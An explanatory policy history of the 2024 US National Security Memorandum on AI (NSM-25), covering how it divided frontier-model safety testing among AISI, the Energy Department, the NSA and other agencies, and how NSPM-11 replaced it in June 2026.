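# How the 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI divided responsibility for frontier AI, and what became of the division

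## The memorandum and the agencies it named

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) was a written order on artificial intelligence from President Joe Biden to US government agencies. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024, and President Donald Trump rescinded and replaced it on 5 June 2026. It dealt mainly with the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were building. Biden wanted the United States to stay ahead in developing such models safely, and he wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use them. He also divided the government's AI responsibilities among agencies. A small civilian institute in the Commerce Department became the companies' main contact and ran unclassified tests. The Department of Energy became responsible for nuclear risks, the National Security Agency (NSA) for classified tests of hacking ability,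 and the intelligence agencies for foreign threats to the American AI industry.

Executive Order 14110 on AI, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the memorandum. Section 4.8 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave his national security adviser and his deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to consult the agencies and submit a draft. The draft was due on 26 July 2024, and Biden signed the final version 90 days later. Section 4.8 required the memorandum to guide the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies in adopting AI, with safeguards for people's rights and safety, and to direct action against adversaries' use of AI. Neither requirement covered who should test a commercial model before its release. Section 3.3 of the final text, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), assigned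 that responsibility.

### What the president could and could not order

A national security memorandum is in effect a letter from the president to the heads of agencies. The name changes with the president. George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives, Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directives, and Trump issues National Security Presidential Memoranda, so the 2026 replacement for NSM-25 is called NSPM-11. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) explains that a new title does not necessarily mean a new kind of instrument. Many of these directives stay secret for years or decades. A directive with continuing effect remains in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a successor changes or withdraws it, so NSM-25 was still in force when Trump took office in January 2025.

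Such a letter has force because the president has authority over his subordinates. Biden could order the Commerce Department to build a testing team by a certain day, but he could not fund the team, because only Congress appropriates money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, a presidential instrument may have the force of law only when the president issues it under one of his granted powers. Section 8 of the memorandum made every task subject to existing law and to "the availability of appropriations", and it gave outsiders no right to sue if an agency did nothing. When Biden's national security adviser announced the memorandum, he said that the White House wanted to work with Congress to fund the memorandum's requirements (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*).

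The memorandum put no duty on any company. By contrast, Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 had used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president certain powers over private industry, to have Commerce require developers to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Until Commerce set other thresholds, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Testing under NSM-25 depended on the companies' consent, and even the instruction to test two models within 180 days was "subject to private sector cooperation". In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), a reporter asked whether the administration would make the companies' voluntary promises binding. A senior official replied that the administration was still working with Congress on proposals for regulation, and that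 the memorandum was about the commitments "the government itself" could make.

*Overlooked Orders* (Galvin, 2024), a legal study of the available national security directives, found that presidents have increasingly used them to shape domestic and economic policy. Biden's instructions to a standards institute in the Commerce Department fit that pattern.

A still-classified annex to NSM-25 covers further sensitive matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. An official on the press call said it "primarily addresses adversary threats". The departments had to report to the president each year on the tasks in the annex as well as the public ones. Because of the annex, the published text is probably a better guide to the testing jobs than to the intelligence jobs.

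### The vocabulary of testing

The memorandum mainly concerns "frontier AI models", which it defines as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance on public benchmarks or similar assessments. The definition sets no fixed size or score, so the category moves as the technology does, and a frontier model of October 2024 would not qualify two years later. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, contrasts these models with older AI. Earlier systems tended to do one job, such as recognising faces or recommending films, while a frontier model can do many, and its developer may not know in advance which dangerous tasks it can perform.

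A second term, "dual-use foundation model", comes from Executive Order 14110. It means a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or could easily be modified to do so. One of the order's examples is helping a non-expert make a chemical or nuclear weapon. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such use. This matters for testing because a refusal shows only that the safeguard worked on that occasion, and testers also want to know what the model could do without it.

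Pre-deployment testing means examining a model before the public can use it. The case for testing early is clearest when the developer plans to publish a model's weights (its parameters), because anyone who downloads them may be able to remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Red-teaming is testing by people who play the attacker. The 2023 order defines it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", usually by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. A red-teamer might pose as a student with an innocent question about uranium, then rephrase and press to see whether the model reveals something sensitive or keeps refusing. Automated evaluations are easier to repeat, because software asks the model prepared questions and scores the answers. Biden ordered the Energy Department to develop both.

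Classified and unclassified tests draw on different knowledge. Staff without security clearances can run an unclassified test, check the answers against published science, and discuss the results freely with the developer. But if a model gives a plausible account of how to build a warhead component, the information needed to check it is often "restricted data", information on weapons design and materials that the Atomic Energy Act keeps secret. A classified test needs people with clearances, secure computers, and a lawful way to move a company's model onto those computers. Its questions may also be secret, which limits what the testers can tell the company afterwards.

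### The agencies in October 2024

**The AI Safety Institute (AISI)** was not yet a year old. Vice President Kamala Harris had announced it around the time of the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency with no regulatory power whose reputation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), rested on more than a century of work in the physical sciences. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a former insider recalls that the institute's main purpose was to design and run the tests that AI companies had already agreed to in voluntary commitments to the White House.

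By June 2024 the institute had offices in San Francisco and Washington, staff from the leading AI companies, and a supporting consortium of more than 280 organisations, according to NIST (2024). On 29 August it gained the access to models that it most needed, when Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let it examine major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). But it was short of money. Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI* (2024) put its funding at no more than $10 million, the lowest figure announced among the comparable bodies it looked at. The Center is an advocacy group that wanted a bigger budget for the institute.

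**The Department of Energy** has 17 national laboratories, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains US nuclear weapons. Biden's 2023 order had already told the department to build tools for judging whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. NNSA experts had also been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, since April 2024, as Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported three weeks after Biden signed the memorandum. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* explains that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes nuclear risks hard for a private firm to evaluate alone.

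**The NSA** intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its director, General Paul Nakasone, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023 and put it inside the agency's existing office for work with private industry, according to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The centre first focused on protecting AI systems from attackers. Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, told a 2024 conference that the agency could add value by protecting AI companies' intellectual property and defending their models, according to an article on the website of the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing. Testing whether a model could help someone break into computers was a different job, though close to the NSA's older skills.

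**The Department of Homeland Security** includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps operators of power grids, hospitals and other essential services defend their systems. Under Executive Order 14110, CISA helped coordinate yearly assessments of the risks of AI in those services. The department also had orders to evaluate how AI might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It knew more about the threats and likely victims than about the models, and NSM-25 gave it a mostly supporting role.

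**The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI)** coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies, including the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency. Its job under the memorandum concerned foreign espionage. The memorandum said that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" American AI research through routes such as investment schemes, insiders and hacking. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced that collecting intelligence on these operations would become a top-tier priority.

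**The National Security Council staff** work in the White House under the national security adviser, who in October 2024 was Jake Sullivan. They have no laboratories and command no agency. Their power comes from convening the departments and controlling what reaches the president, and the reports on AI tests were to reach him through the adviser. The staff had expertise. The transcript of CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) notes that Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, had earlier been the council's director for technology and national security and, before that, a Georgetown University professor. But a new president brings in his own adviser and senior staff.

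### Why the work needed dividing

Sullivan described part of the difficulty in his speech. The government had paid for much of the early work on nuclear physics, space flight and the internet, and so understood those technologies, but private companies had led the recent advances in AI. Officials could learn what a new model was able to do only if its developer gave them access, and developers had little reason to open their unreleased products to half a dozen agencies in turn. A meaningful test of nuclear risk also required knowledge held inside the weapons laboratories, where most AI engineers could not go.

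Executive Order 14110 had given agencies overlapping responsibilities. It told Commerce to write guidance and benchmarks on AI's biological and hacking risks, Energy to build tools covering nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and Homeland Security to assess threats from the same kinds of weapons. By the time Biden issued the memorandum, Anthropic was dealing with the National Nuclear Security Administration and the AI Safety Institute (AISI) under separate arrangements. Section 3.3 of the memorandum was meant to give "additional clarity on agencies' respective roles and responsibilities". On the press call, officials described the memorandum as a "formal charter" for AISI and the institute as the "primary port of call" for American developers.

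A single testing agency would have avoided some of the coordination that followed, but either AISI would have needed weapons secrets and secure facilities to hold them, or the companies would have had to go to a nuclear weapons agency for all testing. The division avoided both. However, the institute with the best access to the companies did not hold the most dangerous knowledge, so the arrangement could work only if the agencies with that knowledge shared their results with it.

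### The main dates

Biden signed NSM-25 in October 2024. AIP, the American Institute of Physics's policy news service, noted at the time that most of its deadlines fell after he would leave office. In January 2025 Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110, but he left the memorandum standing. In June 2025 AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified tests of AI models' hacking ability, and three days later he replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In autumn 2026, after the administration had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The NSA has also renamed its centre, whose web page is now titled *Super Intelligence Security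 Center*.

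## How the memorandum divided the work

Section 3.3 of the White House text contains nearly all the testing jobs. It begins with a general assignment to the Commerce Department, acting through AISI, and goes on to list tasks for particular agencies, most with a number of days attached. The intelligence tasks are in Section 3.2, and Section 6 covers coordination among agencies. Counting from the signing on 24 October 2024 gives these dates:

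| Job | Agency | What Biden ordered | Days allowed | Date due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating the government's own use of AI | Chief AI officers of 11 agencies | Form a coordination group, led by the officers of ODNI and Defense | 45 | 8 December 2024 |
| Intelligence priorities | National Security Council staff and ODNI | Review the priorities and recommend changes, so that agencies better detect foreign threats to US AI | 90 | 22 January 2025 |
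| Classified hacking tests | NSA AI Security Center, with AISI | Develop the ability to test quickly how far a model could speed up cyberattacks | 120 | 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological tests | Energy, mainly through NNSA, with AISI and the NSA | Seek to develop a similar ability, for classified and unclassified tests | 120 | 21 February 2025 |
| First nuclear evaluation | Energy | Evaluate a frontier model within 30 days of NNSA receiving it | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
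| Unclassified tests | AISI | Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
| Guidance for developers | AISI | Explain how to test for and manage the risks of dual-use models | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
| Measures of general ability | AISI | Develop or recommend benchmarks for science, mathematics, coding and reasoning | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
| AI supply chain | ODNI, with other agencies | Identify the critical points and the likeliest ways for foreigners to disrupt or compromise them | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
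| Publication of biological and chemical models | National Science Foundation, with AISI and others | Seek to bring researchers and publishers together to write voluntary standards | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
| Plan for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | Write a roadmap | 210 | 22 May 2025 |
| AI for biosafety | Defense, Health, Energy, Homeland Security and others | Support tools such as software that screens orders for synthetic DNA | 240 | 21 June 2025 |
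| Facilities for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy | Start a pilot project | 270 | 21 July 2025 |
| Report on AISI's tests | AISI | Report to the president through the national security adviser, then at least yearly | 270 | 21 July 2025 |
| Report on nuclear tests | Energy | Report by the same route, then at least yearly | 270 | 21 July 2025 |
| Guidance on computational biology | White House science, security and pandemic offices | Write guidance on its benefits and risks | 540 | 17 April 2026 |
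| Contact with developers | AISI | Arrange voluntary tests and pass on any findings of serious danger | None | Ongoing |
| Advice on chemical and biological tests | Homeland Security | Supply threat information and help interpret results | None | Ongoing |
| Essential services | CISA | Continue its existing duties in applying AISI's guidance | None | Ongoing |
| Sharing results | Every agency that runs or funds tests | Give the results to AISI | 30 after each test | Ongoing |

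Trump took office 88 days after Biden signed the memorandum. The earliest testing deadline was 120 days after the signing, on 21 February 2025, so all the testing deadlines fell in Trump's term. The review of intelligence priorities was also due after the inauguration, by two days. Agencies could start early, and NNSA and AISI had already begun some of the testing work, but Sullivan would leave office before the first reports on it reached the national security adviser's office.

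Analysts noticed the problem within days. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of CSIS pointed out that, whoever won the November election, a new president would be in office for many of the deadlines. In *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Vivek Chilukuri, who directed the think tank's technology programme, wrote that any deadline after 20 January would depend on the next administration "choosing to take up the baton".

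Commentators disagreed about what Trump would do with the memorandum. In Roll Call's *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation predicted that a Trump team "would just pull the plug". Allen and Goldston thought Trump might cancel only some provisions, since he too wanted much more electricity for AI. On 9 December, after Trump's election, Ben Buchanan told a CSIS audience that he expected more continuity than change.

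AISI had the same deadline for testing two models and for publishing guidance on how to test models. John Miller of ITI, a trade group for large technology companies, told Roll Call that the tests were feasible because AISI was already working with developers, but he questioned how the two timelines would "sync up". Josh Wallin of CNAS expected agencies to struggle to hire experts and get them security clearances fast enough. Michael Horowitz, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post covering military AI, said the tasks and deadlines came out of months of detailed discussion among the agencies, which gave some reason for confidence.

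The orders also differ in how much they require. The NSA "shall develop" its testing capability, while Energy "shall seek to develop" its own. AISI had only to "pursue" its two tests, so it could have complied without completing either.

### Subject, secrecy and purpose

The memorandum assigned each test to an agency according to the type of risk, whether the test used classified information, and what the government wanted to learn.

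Nuclear risk was the only subject that Section 3.3(c) removed entirely from Commerce. Energy was to lead on it even when a test used no classified information. The memorandum assigned Commerce hacking, biological risks, chemical weapons, "system autonomy" and "other risks as appropriate". AISI's unclassified tests were also to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS welcomed that but thought privacy tests would work better if Congress first passed a general privacy law to give testers a baseline.

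AISI ran the unclassified tests for hacking risks, and the NSA ran the classified ones. Section 3.3(c) calls the classified tests "complementary", and their results were to go to AISI as far as secrecy rules allowed.

The memorandum assigned responsibility for chemical and biological risks less clearly. AISI had the unclassified tests, but no agency was in charge of the classified ones. Section 3.3(g) says only that "the United States Government" shall advance them. Energy was to provide facilities, Homeland Security was to provide advice, and both were to write the plan for the classified tests with AISI. Because a foreign government might mistake such tests for weapons research, Biden told the planners to include safeguards against that.

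Early summaries misread some of the shared jobs. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) described Homeland Security as responsible for chemical and biological threats, although the department had only a supporting role in the tests. Allen and Goldston wrote that AISI was ordered to work with the NSA on classified hacking tests, but section 3.3(f) required the NSA to build the testing capability in coordination with AISI.

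Section 3.3(d) separates tests by purpose. AISI was to test whether a model endangered the public. Agencies such as the Army and the CIA would decide for themselves whether to use the model, and any agency could run its own tests before buying, even on an unreleased model. A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, set the rules for the government's own use of AI, prohibiting some uses and requiring extra precautions for "high-impact" ones.

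Not everyone distinguished between these purposes. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), a reporter asked about national security agencies adopting commercial AI tools that often make things up. An official replied by mentioning AISI's work and the classified tests, although Section 3.3(d) left that question to the agencies adopting the tools. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned that companies might be similarly confused. A firm whose product a government buyer had dropped might complain to AISI unless AISI made clear which tests were its own.

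Civil liberties lawyers objected to this division for a different reason. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union wrote in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, that it allowed the agencies "to continue policing themselves". He was concerned about watchlists, surveillance and military targeting, which AISI's tests of commercial models would not have covered.

Suppose a company had finished a new model in August 2025 and agreed to every test, all of which were voluntary. It would have contacted AISI, which would have tested whether the model could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and what it could do on its own. The company would also have sent a copy to NNSA by a secure route that the Energy Department had to set up. NNSA would have tested the model unchanged and then, where appropriate, with extra training or other changes that might bring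 out more ability. The NSA would have run its own hacking tests on classified systems. If the Defense Department wanted to buy the model, it would have tested whether the model suited its needs.

The memorandum does not define system autonomy. The term ordinarily means a model's ability to act without step-by-step human direction, and in Section 3.3(c) it is one item in a list, after chemical weapons. The instructions for AISI's two tests add that it had to assess whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, and whether it could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. The memorandum named no specialist agency to help the small institute with this work. It also ordered no classified tests of autonomy, and the topics it listed for AISI's guidance did not include autonomy as a subject of its own. One likely reason is that no department had secret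 expertise in autonomous software comparable to the Department of Energy's knowledge of warheads.

Few of the first reactions discussed this at length. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST 2024), a California think tank, named autonomy among the areas needing more research. Caleb Withers of CNAS raised the issue when discussing AISI's benchmarks. He wrote that the models of 2024 struggled to keep working towards a goal over long periods, and that overcoming this weakness could transform autonomous hacking, weapons-related experiments and military research.

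### One owner or a contact with specialists behind it

Biden's staff made one agency responsible for both secret and public tests of nuclear weapons risks. They could have done the same for other risks, but instead chose a civilian contact that could call on specialists.

Withers made the best case for the specialists. He wrote that adding high-quality data from a field often makes a general model much more capable in that field, and that governments hold much of the data that matters for national security. A hostile state could therefore get more out of an American model than an ordinary user could. Testers need similar data to measure that danger, and AISI had no access to it. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, made a similar argument, telling Axios that her agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for nuclear evaluations.

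The case for a civilian contact was that companies already accepted it. AISI had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Parrish and colleagues reported that ITI praised the prominent role the memorandum gave AISI. Withers also liked the instruction to build an "enduring capability" for testing. By contrast, much of what Biden's 2023 order asked for was one-time reports.

But dividing a risk also made someone responsible for coordinating the work on it. Shea-Blymyer counted eight deliverables, due within a year, for which AISI had full or partial responsibility. Four were AISI's alone (the two tests, the guidance, the benchmarks and the yearly report), and the rest involved other agencies. Until then, he wrote, AISI had only developed guidance and best practices. Now it had to do technical research, deal with industry and coordinate parts of the government much larger than itself, while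 its role and those of the "expert agencies" remained unclear. He called AISI a "natural vertex" for the work and did not ask for a merger, but he thought it needed more money, staff and institutional support.

Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in Just Security that many of the requirements would fall to "a non-national security entity under the Commerce Department". He saw a role for such work but mainly worried that it might hold back American companies. The R Street Institute separately called for the memorandum to be reassessed regularly as the technology and the threats changed.

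Chilukuri thought the White House was right to treat AI as a matter for the whole national security establishment, but he warned that agencies "often resist reform" and expected the plan to need years of sustained pressure from the top. That condition was hard to meet because President Biden signed the memorandum 88 days before he left office. A single agency with its own budget and director would have depended less on White House attention, though a new president could have redirected it too.

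There is also a technical argument for making one body responsible for testing. A frontier model is general, so an improvement in planning or persistence may make it more dangerous in several fields at once. Testers who each examine one field could each find a modest change and miss the larger combined increase in danger. AISI's benchmarks for reasoning and coding were the memorandum's main protection against that.

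On balance, the specialists' case is convincing for nuclear risk, where the law restricts who may see the relevant information. It is weaker for chemical and biological risks, where the government had to coordinate three agencies but gave none of them the lead. For hacking, the arrangement was workable in principle because a named body was responsible for each side, but much depended on how freely the NSA could talk to a civilian institute.

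The memorandum's coordination group would not have solved this, because it dealt with the government's use of AI and its 11 listed agencies did not include Commerce. Other departments could join, though, if they were on the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for sensitive government networks. AISI filled some of the gap in November 2024 by setting up TRAINS, a joint testing taskforce with members from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, more than 10 agencies were taking part by May 2026.

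### What nobody was told to do

The memorandum gave nobody the power to stop or delay a model's release. If AISI or another agency concluded that a model could be used to significantly harm public safety, AISI was to tell the developer and pass on any recommendations for reducing the risk. The developer could still release the model, with no waiting period. The memorandum did not define "significantly". The Department of Energy could recommend "corrective action" on nuclear risks, including steps to protect restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act. This provision came closest to binding law, but the recommendation went to the president and placed no new duty on the developer.

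At the CSIS event, Buchanan acknowledged that the government had "very little control over what companies put out", though he thought it wonderful that private industry was leading and paying for the work. Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, was less positive in Just Security, where he described the government as a facilitator, coordinator and customer for a technology it did not control.

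The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, wanted Congress and the White House to go further. In the *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), the institute's policy specialist Hamza Chaudhry praised the stronger role for AISI and called for a move from voluntary commitments to "compulsory requirements for safe AI". Under such rules, a test could have affected a model's release, but someone would still have had to decide which agency's finding counted and what happened when two agencies disagreed.

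The public text also names no one to lead the overall response to an emergency, and Section 3.3 sets no deadline for choosing a leader. Suppose the NSA found, a week before a model's launch, that it could break into the control systems of power stations. AISI would tell the company, and the national security adviser would presumably call a meeting. If criminals were already using a released model, CISA would help protect the power companies and the FBI would help find the criminals. The classified annex may deal with some of this where a foreign adversary is involved, but it looks less likely to cover an accident, or a crime committed with an American product.

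Biden specified no funding for any of these jobs and left that to Congress. The Department of Energy had to build and maintain secure testing facilities, and AISI had to find people able to test the best models. Sullivan complained that federal spending on non-defence research had fallen significantly, but he reported "strong bipartisan signals of support" in Congress for funding the memorandum.

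The memorandum gave Congress no formal role. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, noted in Just Security that the agencies had to send several reports to the president or his adviser and none to Congress. Congress would have to fund the tests, but the memorandum did not entitle it to see the results.

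## How long the memorandum stayed in force and what replaced it

NSM-25 stayed in force more than 16 months longer than Executive Order 14110, which had called for it. On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The list included Executive Order 14110 but not NSM-25, so the memorandum's instructions to agencies still applied.

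Those instructions were under review, however. In Section 3(c) of the same order, Trump told his national security adviser to examine every Biden-era national security memorandum for "harm to national security, domestic resilience, and American values" and to recommend within 45 days, by 6 March, which ones to rescind. The first testing deadlines fell during that period, on 21 February, when the memorandum was still in force but could be rescinded.

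The revocation also left gaps in the memorandum's wording, because some of its definitions came from Executive Order 14110 and some of CISA's duties were based on the same order. Officials could still look up the old text, so this was probably more a nuisance than an obstacle.

A second review began three days later. In the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump told his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to look for obstacles to American AI dominance among all actions "taken pursuant to" Executive Order 14110. He did not name NSM-25, but it fitted that description because Biden had opened it by stating that it fulfilled Section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110. Agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind the agency actions that the advisers identified, but they cannot rescind a president's memorandum. At most, a department could have dropped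 work it had begun under NSM-25.

Trump was more specific about the government's civilian use of AI. He gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, 60 days to revise two of its memoranda, one of which was the civilian counterpart of the framework Biden had published alongside NSM-25. OMB replaced that memorandum with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) on 3 April 2025. Trump did not replace the national security rules until 14 months later.

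The best evidence that NSM-25 survived the first review is the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025), dated 14 March 2025, eight days after the adviser's recommendations were due. In it, Trump revoked 18 more of Biden's actions, including national security memoranda on the foreign policy workforce and on arms sales, but he again left out NSM-25. The adviser's recommendations are not public, so Trump may have wanted to keep the memorandum or may only have postponed the decision.

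### Fifteen months without a public word

Between that order and June 2026, no published official document appears to have treated NSM-25 as either binding or no longer in force. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a September report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, came closest to a review. It listed 94 current AI requirements on federal agencies, drawn from 14 laws, orders and guidance documents that did not include NSM-25. The omission is weak evidence of the memorandum's status, because the report counted only requirements that applied or mattered across the whole government, and the memorandum mostly assigned tasks to named agencies.

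The silence is weak evidence in either direction. Seven agencies had to report to the president in detail on their work under the memorandum by 21 July 2025, then annually for at least five years. These reports were to go through the national security adviser, so the public would not necessarily have learned whether the agencies wrote them.

Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, a forecast for the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out that Trump could informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of the memorandum before he issued any formal policy. There is no public evidence that he did, but such an instruction might not have become public.

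Shaw counted more than 80 compulsory assignments in the memorandum. He expected Trump to cut the provisions on discrimination and bias first, since they were easy to separate from the rest. He thought the testing provisions might survive because they put no obligations on companies and concerned national security, though he warned that a strong push for deregulation could end them. He expected the work against foreign theft of AI to continue, perhaps with China named more openly. He also thought the provisions on computing infrastructure and recruiting experts were likely to survive. He was unsure about skilled immigration, which Biden had called a national security priority.

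Shaw's forecast was a good guide to the new administration's interests. The 2026 replacement has provisions on secure computing, hiring and foreign threats, but none on discrimination or bringing in experts from abroad. Its public text does not name China. But Trump never trimmed NSM-25 in the way Shaw's subject headings suggested. The provisions on bias and testing stayed on paper until all of them ended on the same day. Shaw had allowed for this, noting that the administration might find it "more convenient to repeal the entire document".

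### What Trump ordered in NSPM-11

NSPM-11 is about six pages long, while the official copy of NSM-25 runs to more than 20. It concerns the "national security enterprise", meaning the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Trump organised the policy under four "pillars":

- **Adoption** means getting the most advanced models to national security staff quickly.
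- **Adaptation** means using commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers, and building systems in-house where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
- **Assurance** means making sure that the systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it.
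- **Accountability** means that commanders and agency heads answer for how their people use AI. It also covers a ban on using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance.

As part of assurance, agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year. The background was a dispute in which the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on barring the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

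Lawyers and former officials doubted that the text would settle much by itself. Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University told Breaking Defense (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*) that she was waiting to see what the policy "looks like in a clause". In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring likewise expected agencies to turn the four pillars into contract requirements.

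Section 3(f) is a single sentence that rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Trump did not define "associated guidance". The obvious candidate is the framework on the government's own use of AI, which Biden had ordered in NSM-25. The phrase could also cover the rules that each department had to write to match the framework and, less plausibly, the testing guidance that AISI was to write for developers.

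The rescission took effect at once, but Trump gave the Committee on National Security Systems and OMB 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to write a policy on AI in national security systems. The Pentagon had the same deadline for updating Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, and a new classified annex was also due by then. The old framework may therefore have been gone for up to three months without a replacement. The same may be true of the old annex, which Trump did not mention separately. Existing law still applied throughout.

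### Whether anyone inherited the testing jobs

Biden addressed his memorandum to 26 officials, and Trump addressed his to 15. Trump dropped the Secretary of Commerce, the Secretary of Health and Human Services and the director of the National Science Foundation, and his additions included the director of the government's personnel office. He kept the Secretary of Energy on the list but assigned him work on computing facilities, data sharing and partnerships with industry, without mentioning NNSA or nuclear risk. CAISI, as AISI was by then called, does not appear in Trump's memorandum.

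The tests Trump ordered in NSPM-11 were for AI used in national security work. The NSA director (acting for the Pentagon) and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for this testing, and a planned "AI test range" was also for national security uses. Biden had kept such tests separate from AISI's work and left them to the agencies that would use the AI. NSPM-11 contains almost nothing on the tests Biden had assigned to AISI and its partners.

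| Job in NSM-25 | Who had it | Counterpart in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Main contact for AI developers | AISI | None; agencies are to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable" |
| Unclassified tests before release | AISI | None |
| Classified hacking tests | NSA AI Security Center | None, but Executive Order 14409 had covered them three days earlier |
| Nuclear and radiological tests | Energy, mainly NNSA | None |
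| Classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | None |
| Sending test results to AISI within 30 days | Every agency that ran or funded tests | None |
| Yearly reports on test findings | AISI and Energy | None |
| Tests of AI for the government's own use | The agencies considering it | Standard methods from the NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence |

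Section 4(c) contains the nearest thing to a public-safety test. It orders the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence director and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-teaming exercises. But the stated aim is to help secure the companies' technology, including against rivals who copy a model by training their own on its answers. Red-teaming a company's defences against theft would not reveal whether its model could help a customer make a nerve agent.

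It is therefore fair to conclude that Trump removed the division of public-safety testing without writing a new one in NSPM-11. Hacking is an exception, because of the order he had signed on 2 June. The new classified annex might assign some of the other jobs, but it is unlikely to instruct the Commerce Department, because NSPM-11 itself leaves out the Commerce Secretary.

The third qualification, which matters most in practice, is that an agency can lose an assignment and still have the authority to do the work. Section 7 of NSPM-11 preserves every power that agencies hold by law, and GAO's list included statutory duties for NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI. AISI had signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI two months before Biden issued his memorandum, so its successor did not need NSM-25 to keep testing their models. The successor did lose a presidential instruction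 that other agencies could not easily ignore, including the rule that they send it their results.

### How much changed

The Trump administration described its directive as a sharp break from NSM-25. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and encouraged dangerous dependence on single suppliers. The first charge presumably refers to the provisions on discrimination and bias. The second is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's text, in which Biden ordered a working group to recommend purchasing rules that would keep the AI market competitive and make bidding easier for companies without experienced contracting teams. Agencies may still have come to depend on one supplier, but Trump's administration was doing the buying for more than 16 of the 19 months that NSM-25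 was in force.

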